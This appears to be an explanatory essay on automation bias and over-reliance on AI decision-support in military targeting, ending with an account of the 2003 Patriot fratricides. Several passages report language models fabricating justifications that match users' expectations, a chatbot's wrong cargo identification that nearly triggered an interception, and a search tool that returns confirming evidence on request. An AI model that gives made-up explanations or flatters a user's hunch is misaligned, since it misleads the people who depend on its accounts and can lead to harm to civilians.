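# Over-reliance on AI in military decision-making, and what test-range experiments can and cannot show about it

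## What counts as over-reliance on a machine, and how is it measured?

A *decision-support system* is software that gives a person information, a classification or a recommended action, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to help people identify objects, choose targets and select weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists tasks that the software can assist with, including telling friendly forces from enemy ones, routing units, allocating supplies and generating *courses of action* (proposed military plans, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against which targets). One of its examples is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) with other data to help staff identify targets. Software of this kind might mark a vehicle in a drone image as a probable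 rocket launcher. An analyst then looks at the image and agrees or disagrees, and a commander decides whether to strike.

An autonomous weapon works differently: once someone has switched it on, it selects and engages targets with no further human decision. Its users also rely on a machine, but they do their relying in advance, when they choose to activate it in a given place for a given time. With a decision-support system the choice comes round again at every recommendation, so there is something to count. (The line gets thin in practice. If an operator has ten seconds to veto a strike that the software proposes, it is debatable whether that person is taking advice or supervising a weapon.)

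*Over-reliance* means following a machine more than its accuracy and the consequences of its errors warrant. Applying this definition requires knowing how often the machine is right and how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake are. The usual research definition leaves out the consequences, which causes problems discussed later.

### From the cockpit to the command post

The vocabulary comes from aviation psychology. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults, and psychologists wanted to know how this had affected pilots' own checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, applied the term *automation bias* to errors people make when automated cues become a shortcut that replaces "vigilant information seeking and processing". More broadly, it is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount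 contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong machine advice, which is a *commission error*, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it, which is an *omission error*.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and responded to gauges that strayed into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and the map were always right but the aid could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

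Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Overall, however, they got 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students, because the aid improved their performance on the far more numerous events it got right. Whether this was a good trade depends on the consequences of errors on the twelve events the aid got wrong, and errors in a laboratory have none.

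Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and its opposite, neglecting automation, *disuse*. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefits.

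Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore the *base rate*, meaning how common the target is among all the cases examined. Suppose that 10 vehicles in 10,000 carry missiles, and that a detector flags 90% of those ten and only 1% of the others. It will flag 9 missile carriers and about 100 harmless vehicles, so roughly eleven alerts in twelve are false. An operator who learns to ignore the alerts is behaving sensibly, but will sooner or later ignore a real one. By 2001 the US Army's laboratory had adopted the terms misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the observation that operators often under-use automated aids and also often rely on them too much.

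Research on forecasting later introduced the term *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting machine advice that is right or better than one's own judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In one, participants played a business-school admissions officer and predicted how well real applicants had later done. Some of them first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, with the true result after each. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

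That paper concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in a footnote to *Algorithm appreciation* that others have cited it as proof that people dislike algorithms. Their own finding was that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two results are compatible if people favor a machine at first but stop relying on it after seeing it make a mistake. An operator's reliance would then depend a good deal on which errors the operator has seen.

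The goal is *calibrated reliance*, which is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. If a classifier is excellent at identifying tanks in open desert but poor at identifying the same tanks under trees, a calibrated operator follows it in the desert and checks it in the woods. An operator who follows it 90% of the time everywhere, because its average accuracy is 90%, relies on it too much in the woods and too little in the desert.

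### Four outcomes of advice

When the machine's classification differs from the operator's own, the machine's advice may be right or wrong, and the operator may follow or reject it. Kahn and colleagues code the results roughly as follows.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (a commission error) | Correct rejection |

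Cases of agreement have no place in the table. If the machine and the operator both call a contact hostile, nobody can tell whether the operator leaned on the machine or simply thought the same thing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* is one of the papers that leave such cases out for this reason; *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) then scores people on two separate scales, one for relying on the machine when it is right and one for relying on themselves when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the restriction into the definition itself. They define a person's reliance level as

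$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

where $y^{H}$ is the answer the person would have given alone, $y^{AI}$ is the machine's answer and $a$ is the person's final choice. In words, it is the probability that the person goes with the machine, given that the machine and the person differ.

The term $y^{H}$, the answer the person would have given without help, is difficult to measure. Experimenters usually ask for an answer, show the machine's advice and then ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found a step-by-step procedure of this kind in 20 of them. An operator at work has little reason to write down a first guess before looking at the screen, so a log of only the machine's recommendations and the final decisions cannot be used to measure reliance, however many entries it has. A 95% approval rate in such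 a log might mean that operators were rubber-stamping the recommendations, or that the machine was good and competent people agreed with it.

The table also does not capture omission errors, because they involve no advice to follow or reject. Measuring them requires a comparison group that works without the machine, which Skitka had. Plans are harder to score than single answers. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), experiments on AI advice have typically used systems that output a single label, which a person essentially either accepts or rejects. A proposed course of action has many parts. If a commander keeps the aircraft, changes the weapons and delays the operation by an hour, the experimenter has to decide how closely the commander followed the advice before counting the response.

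The label "automation bias" in the lower left cell may not always fit, because a single commission error does not show that the operator was biased. If the machine is usually right and the operator had no way to recognize the bad case, following the machine was the correct decision. The label fits much better where the operator had the means to check, which is why Kahn and colleagues count only the easier rounds of their task. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe why these errors happen and so lead to remedies, such as more training, that do not address all the causes.

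People can over-rely on a machine without any mental lapse, because checking its answer takes time and effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) contains a simple model in which a rational person accepts the machine's answer even though their own careful answer would be more accurate, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. A choice that is rational for the analyst can still be over-reliance from the army's point of view, because the analyst saves two minutes while other people suffer the consequences of a wrong strike.

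### A hundred disputed contacts

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Two operators label radar contacts as hostile or harmless with advice from a machine. Each operator at first disagrees with the machine on 100 contacts, of which the machine is right on 80 and the operator on 20. Operator A follows 55% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice, while Operator B follows all the advice.

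| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 44 | 80 |
| Right advice rejected | 36 | 0 |
| Wrong advice followed | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 | 0 |
| **Correct final answers** | **62** | **80** |

B is clearly the better operator by accuracy. A rejected 36 pieces of good advice, and a researcher who counted only correct answers would classify A as algorithm-averse and recommend more trust in the machine.

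Suppose that in all these cases the machine's label was "hostile" and the operator's was "harmless". Following wrong advice then means firing at a harmless contact, and rejecting right advice means letting a hostile one pass. If the commander regards the first error as ten times as bad as the second, A's errors add up to 36 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 56 units of harm, and B's to 20 × 10 = 200. B gives 18 more correct answers than A but does more than three times as much harm.

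Which operator is better depends on the ratio, here set at ten. If following wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, A's total harm is 36 + 2*k* and B's is 20*k*. The totals are equal at *k* = 2, with B the better operator below that and A above it. An operator who ignored the machine completely would reject 80 pieces of right advice, for a total of 80, which at *k* = 10 is also lower than B's 200.

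This follows from a general rule for an operator who cannot tell good advice from bad. If the advice is right with probability *p*, following it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*k* and rejecting it has an expected loss of *p*, so following is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). At *k* = 10 the threshold is about 91%, so B over-relies on the machine even though it is right in 80% of disputes.

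The weights can also be reversed. On a ship under missile attack, rejecting a correct warning may be ten times as bad as accepting a false one. A's weighted error total is then 36 × 10 + 2 = 362 and B's is 20, although neither has behaved differently. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the worse failure in its medical setting, because acting on an incorrect answer may mean a wrong dose, while caution is usually safe; air defence has no such safe default.

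Costs still do not explain why A does so well at *k* = 10. A follows the machine in 46 disputes out of 100, so A's reliance level is 0.46. An operator C who also followed the machine 46 times, but at random, would have the same reliance level. On average, C would follow about 37 pieces of right advice and 9 of wrong, and C's cost would be about 135. A's advantage over C comes entirely from knowing which advice to take.

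Guo and colleagues separate these two sources of loss. *Reliance loss* comes from following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. They introduced the distinction to resolve a contradiction in the literature. In many studies, people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But when researchers look at the individual errors, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and they call it over-reliance. These descriptions cannot both be right, and they point to different remedies. Someone whose overall level of reliance is off may just need to be told how accurate the machine is, while someone who follows it in the wrong cases needs better information about each case or a stronger reason to look at it.

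The 80% is the machine's accuracy on *disputed* contacts. If the machine and the operator also agreed, correctly, on another 900, the machine would be right on 980 contacts out of 1,000, and its maker could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. An operator who mistook that figure for the machine's accuracy in disputes would believe it exceeded the 91% threshold and would follow every recommendation, as B did.

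### Stated trust and observed reliance

People's answers about whether they trust a machine are a poor guide to how they use it, although asking them is the easiest way to study reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and the two can diverge in either direction. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Another may trust it strongly, never assess its advice, and come to no harm because the system happens to be accurate. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

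Skitka's students, for example, guessed on average that the aid gave correct notice of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. A questionnaire would have classed them as mild sceptics, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong directives. Students who thought the aid erred more often did make somewhat fewer mistakes, but the correlations were modest. More recently, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and civilians of similar age had nearly equal scores for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), although the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

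Interviews after the event can also mislead, because people may misremember what they saw. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots in airline-type cockpits had a set of cues to check. When they later described how they had reached their decisions, they were prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who sincerely reports having verified a target may likewise be wrong.

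The better evidence on reliance comes from watching people make decisions, but this evidence is limited for military purposes. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which recruited novices, and found no agreed way of scoring the results.

### Where the measuring happens

Evidence about military AI comes from several settings, which news reports often fail to distinguish. In a *survey experiment*, respondents work through a scenario on a screen, and researchers randomly vary what each one sees. For example, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with a human or an AI adviser. A *simulator* reproduces a vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings by computer, with a real crew at the controls or no people at all. A *test range* is a controlled, instrumented area of land, sea or airspace where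 crews try out real equipment under set conditions. In an *operational test*, a system's ordinary users try it under conditions meant to resemble combat.

Not every trial on a test range is an operational test, though operational tests often take place there. If the manufacturer's pilots fly the aircraft, the trial may produce plenty of data about the machine but none about how an ordinary squadron would use it.

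## Why might armed forces trust machine recommendations too much?

Critics who warn about over-reliance in armed forces usually describe working conditions that could lead even a careful officer to accept bad advice: too many recommendations, a machine with a good record, answers that sound expert, a search that returns whatever the user hoped for, or an order to accept the machine's advice. These arguments have different weaknesses, and a remedy for one condition may do nothing about another.

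### More recommendations than anyone can check

Software can produce recommendations faster than staff can examine them, and commanders want to act before the target moves. Staff therefore have less and less time to check each recommendation, until the person approving it no longer has any basis for refusing.

Witnesses at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a September 2026 hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not prove effective human control, according to the Iranian news site Young Journalists Club in *هشدار سنتکام نشان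 میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, find the trouble earlier in the process. From reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023, they argue that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. A commander who spent a full hour on every nomination would still be choosing from a list that software had helped to draw up. (Omission errors are a particular problem here, because nobody reviews a candidate that never reached the list.)

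The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), puts the capacity of the Maven system at about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. If a proper check took ten minutes, 5,000 checks would take about 830 hours, or the work of 104 people on eight-hour shifts, which an army could provide. Whether approval becomes a formality depends on staff hours per recommendation, so it can't be judged from the machine's output alone. Processing a target is also different from asking someone to approve a strike on it.

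A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the 2026 campaign against Iran, said in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) that AI supports the initial screening of data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. But the time saved could instead go into producing more targets, and Manson's reporting suggests that it does. She describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. The story is suggestive, but Manson does not report how many of those targets were right.

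Critics accept that a human approves machine recommendations, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's reply that "humans make decisions", quoted in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), does not address their concern. A better reply is that delay is risky too, and that commanders have never been able to check everything. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the limits of AI decision support, cites General Colin Powell's rule that a commander needs at least 40% of the information about a situation but should not wait for more than 70%, because by then it is often too late to act. By that reasoning, leaving a recommendation unchecked is not always a mistake. But somebody still has to decide which recommendations can safely go unchecked, and doing so also takes time.

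### A machine that is usually right

People may also check less because checking rarely finds a mistake. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues to argue that problems of control can get worse as AI improves. As the machine takes over more of the work, the operator is left watching displays, and their attention and skills decline. They are then less likely to notice when the machine fails and less able to do the job without it.

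The more often a machine is right, the less incentive operators have to check its recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that each check takes five minutes and always exposes a mistake if there is one. If the machine is right 80% of the time, an operator finds an average of one mistake for every 25 minutes of checking. If it is right 99% of the time, finding one takes more than eight hours. Someone who has spent a whole shift confirming that the machine was right has little reason to be as thorough the next day.

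Less checking doesn't necessarily lead to more wrong decisions, though. If a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch 80% of its mistakes, 2% of cases end in a wrong decision. If the machine then improves until it is wrong in only 2% of cases and the operators stop checking altogether, the rate of wrong decisions is still 2%, and the operators have much less work. Any further improvement in the machine brings the rate below 2%.

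The accuracy argument therefore needs another premise. It could be that the remaining mistakes are worse than the ones that have gone, or that accuracy falls somewhere without the operators realising it. Probasco and colleagues offer support for the second premise. Modern AI systems are prone to fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Models that had successfully predicted shopping trends, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany. Operators cannot always see such a decline. If a machine that is right 99% of the time at home is right only 70% of the time in a new theatre of war, operators who have stopped checking will pass on every wrong recommendation,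 which is 30% of the total.

It is also unclear how many military systems are accurate enough for this to apply. An article in the defence-policy publication War on the Rocks cites US Army evaluations in which Maven, as of 2024, identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Operators would often see such a system fail, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The figures are two years old, and according to the article, nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed.

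### Fluent answers

When a staff officer asks a colleague about an enemy battery and gets back exact coordinates and a ranked list of targets, the officer can reasonably infer that somebody has done the work, because a colleague who knew little would probably have been vaguer. A language model can write precise, articulate text whether or not it has good grounds for it, but people still treat its precision as a sign of reliability.

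The article in War on the Rocks warns of excessive deference and cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made things up in roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries. The width of that range matters as much as its top end, because an officer who has found a model dependable on one kind of question may have learned little about how it does on another.

Asking the model to explain itself may not help. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models fabricated justifications that fitted the user's expectations and did not reflect how the models had reached their answers. Other research they cite found that such explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Asking "how do you know?" is an ordinary and useful check on a human subordinate, but a language model may answer with more persuasive text and no new evidence.

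Probasco and colleagues also worry about the chat format. Some early products appeared to be all-purpose assistants that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. The researchers expect the format to encourage operators to think of such a system as something like a human companion and to use it for tasks that nobody has tested it on.

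A near miss in the spring of 2026 fits this account closely. According to 444's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by CNN, an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about an intelligence report on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public and classified information and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it on, so the chatbot's guess now had the same format as an analyst's considered judgment. US forces planned to intercept the ship because it was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake only when they examined the report closely, just before the operation. The story rests on four unnamed sources, who differed on how far the preparations had gone.

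Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, says the chatbot in the case described in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* was not a specialised targeting tool and probably should not have had this role. His point is fair, but general-purpose assistants remain a worry because people can easily turn to them for jobs outside their tested range.

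The effect of fluency might also wear off. The article in War on the Rocks also predicts that operators will learn to distrust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and will bypass it in the field. Both of its predictions could come true if operators defer to the model at first and then avoid it once they see its errors. But they need feedback to learn this, and an intelligence analyst may never find out what a ship was carrying if nobody boarded it.

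### Evidence for a hunch

Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, became Central Command's first adviser on AI in 2023 (CENTCOM, *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore*, 2023). In an interview in autumn 2026, he described a different way to go wrong. The account comes second-hand from Young Journalists Club, which reprints an article by the Iranian agency Fars. The article is openly hostile to the US military, so its wording calls for some caution, though the scenario itself makes sense.

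Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. This person asks an AI system for evidence that the idea is true instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm it, even though the house may still be entirely the wrong target.

The system has collected whatever fits the theory and left out the rest, as the user asked, and it could do this without inventing anything. According to the article, the 15,000 items also may not be independent, since many could come from a single source or repeat the same data.

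Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the size of the pile means so little. Let *M* stand for "the house is military", *C* for "the house is civilian" and *E* for "the search returned a large pile of supporting items". Then

$$\frac{\Pr(M \mid E)}{\Pr(C \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid M)}{\Pr(E \mid C)} \times \frac{\Pr(M)}{\Pr(C)}$$

The evidence affects the result only through the first fraction on the right, which compares how likely such a pile is for a military house with how likely it is for a civilian one. In a heavily watched district, a search for suspicious signs might produce a large pile for nearly any address. Suppose it does so for 95% of military houses and 90% of civilian ones, and the user initially sees a 5% chance that a house is military. The pile raises this to about 5.3%. A single observation that is found at 60%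 of military houses and only 3% of civilian ones would raise it to about 51%.

The usual measurements would miss this kind of failure, in which a user asks the machine for agreement and gets it, because Guo and colleagues define reliance using cases where the person and the machine disagree. The error began with the user, but the machine's agreement made it look like a finding. Probasco and colleagues raise a related concern that a system's biases may become stronger when they match its operators' personal or cultural biases.

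A human staff officer told to "find me something on that house" can make the same mistake, though more slowly. The user could also ask the system for evidence against the theory. REASON, an American research programme, aims to build software that challenges intelligence analysts' conclusions, and Moore recommends examining the chain of evidence and weighing independent sources before any final decision. The problem therefore lies largely in the question people ask, which should make it easier to fix than a flaw in the model. But a person with a hunch and little time has no strong motive to ask for opposing evidence.

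### Deference by order

An operator may also follow the machine because someone has told them to. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 fighter launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle at which the aircraft climbs away, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual instructs them to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

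The pilot may have excellent judgment but has a good reason not to use it, so nobody would call this automation bias. The example supports deferring to the machine because the task is narrow, follows known physics and goes much the same way every time.

The same deference becomes a problem when an organisation demands it in a task without those features. An organisation can do this without an explicit order, by cutting the staff who used to do the checking or judging analysts by how many reports they send. Probasco and colleagues warn that assumptions about speed and staffing can put pressure on commanders to "do more with less", and they cite reports that Israel's forces changed their policy after October 2023 and reduced human review of AI-generated targets. Some veteran intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, told CNN that analysts now face pressure to produce and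 pass on intelligence faster, according to 444.

An organisation can over-rely on a machine in this way even if the operator has no bias. Manson's artillery targeter may have clicked "accept" because he trusted the machine too much, or because his unit expected a certain number of targets by noon. His clicks would look the same in a log either way. Training him to be more sceptical might help if trust was the cause, but it would do little if he was trying to meet a quota.

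Kahn replies that armed forces can direct how their people use equipment, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, to a degree that few civilian employers can. An organisation that can order its people to defer to a machine can also order them to check its recommendations, and can provide the staff to do so. Whether it will use that power in the middle of a war depends on its incentives.

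### Distrust, missed advice and human error

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence from that setting. He argues that they overlook algorithm aversion, even though people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as in a decision to strike. His own experiment with two colleagues found no automation bias, but he cautions that it is a single study.

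This objection is strongest against the arguments from accuracy and fluency, which depend on what people come to believe about the machine. It is weaker against the arguments from speed and organisation, because an analyst who deeply distrusts a system may still accept its output if they lack the time or permission to do anything else.

Another reply is that ignoring good advice can also do harm. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports a claim by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, that the tool saved many aircraft in the campaign against Iran. Conley is describing his own service's tool, so this is hardly independent evidence. Still, anyone who proposes slower, more careful checking ought to estimate the harm the delay would cause, which critics of over-reliance seldom do.

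Human staffs also make mistakes without AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI might eventually reduce civilian casualties. He cited an analysis, described by The Western Journal, that attributed about half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to mistaken identification. That is a strong reason to want better identification, but it doesn't show that software provides it, and human analysts did better than Maven in the Army's evaluations. The relevant comparison is between a staff with the machine and the same staff without it, under the same time pressure.

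### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that fast target production can erode restraint in war even if the machine makes no mistakes and its users trust it exactly as much as they should. Shereshevsky considers this danger more profound than automation bias.

The argument starts from international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight. It forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and permits others without requiring them. Armies have usually struck far fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes because they held back for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find or attack every lawful target. Decision-support systems weaken that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human staff might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or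 about 18,000 a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that one strike in ten kills a civilian and that each strike is lawful because the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A hundred strikes would kill 10 civilians, and 18,000 would kill 1,800. These deaths would occur without any operator accepting a wrong recommendation, so tests of accuracy and calibrated reliance could give perfect scores and would not detect the problem.

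More careful checking would help here only if it happened to slow the whole process down. Shereshevsky and Shany instead propose legal rules. One would presume a strike unlawful if it relied on a decision-support system and the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that someone would have to define "high-value" and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

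Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. It assumes that limited capacity used to hold armies back and that they will use the extra capacity that software gives them. When enemies who hate each other fight in a dense city, an army without such software might still attack everything it could find. He leaves open how much less destruction there would be without it.

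## What did the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns show?

People arguing about military decision support often cite two accidents that predate modern AI, usually as opposites. In 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft after their system reported enemy missiles, which at first looks like automation bias. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's computers held accurate data about the aircraft, which at first looks like algorithm aversion. Neither label fits the public record well, and that record is unusually full for both accidents, with recorded data, witness statements and official findings.

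### A missile system with two modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked with the system for more than 35 years, much of that time for the Army, when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely.

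When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with the results that it kept relying on automatic mode after the war.

Patriot's task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was again to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

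### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun to descend, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. An RAF board of inquiry reconstructed the events in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004).

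The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

The crew checked the symbol by querying the track with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

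The Tornado did not answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could interrogate aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was there.

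The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and included little about the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise false alarms. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After this loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone switched it back to ready.

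About a week later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the error to "ghost tracks," false ballistic missile tracks that the radars' pulses could produce when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired.

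The interceptor flew towards a target that did not exist. Near the end of its flight, its own seeker switched on and picked up the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley considers this hindsight bias.

### What earlier tests had found

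The Army had a warning about the kind of mistake that destroyed the Tornado. Ding quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who reports that operational testing had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the problem or covered it in operator training. Hawley recalls that some similar incidents had occurred in operational tests after 1991. Pilots also knew about the problem, and feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. Between the two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, causing no casualties.

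The faults in IFF were also familiar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. However, Ding thinks the ghost tracks would have been difficult to discover during development.

Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, a contractor first settles the requirements, then designs and builds the system, and only then lets soldiers test it. By then, changing the design is slow and expensive. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway, having already spent the money.

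This explains why the software stayed the same, but it is less convincing for the training, because adding a few false alarms to crew drills would not have required a new design. Hawley's account explains the training better. After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews, trained them less, and judged them by whether they could carry out set drills. A crew that stopped to question a missile symbol would probably have done poorly on that measure.

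Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This account deserves some suspicion because it comes from Hawley himself and shows him to have been right, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and that the operating protocol was largely automatic.

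In response to the losses, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, with practice on incidents like those of 2003. In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced something they had not trained for.

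### How much does trust explain?

Hawley considers unwarranted trust in the automation a major contributor to the losses. By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot units engaged nine real ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to only one for every 20,500 sorties, but trusting the automation was risky because they made up 18% of the eleven engagements. On these figures, the Tornado was the only target that a Patriot crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war.

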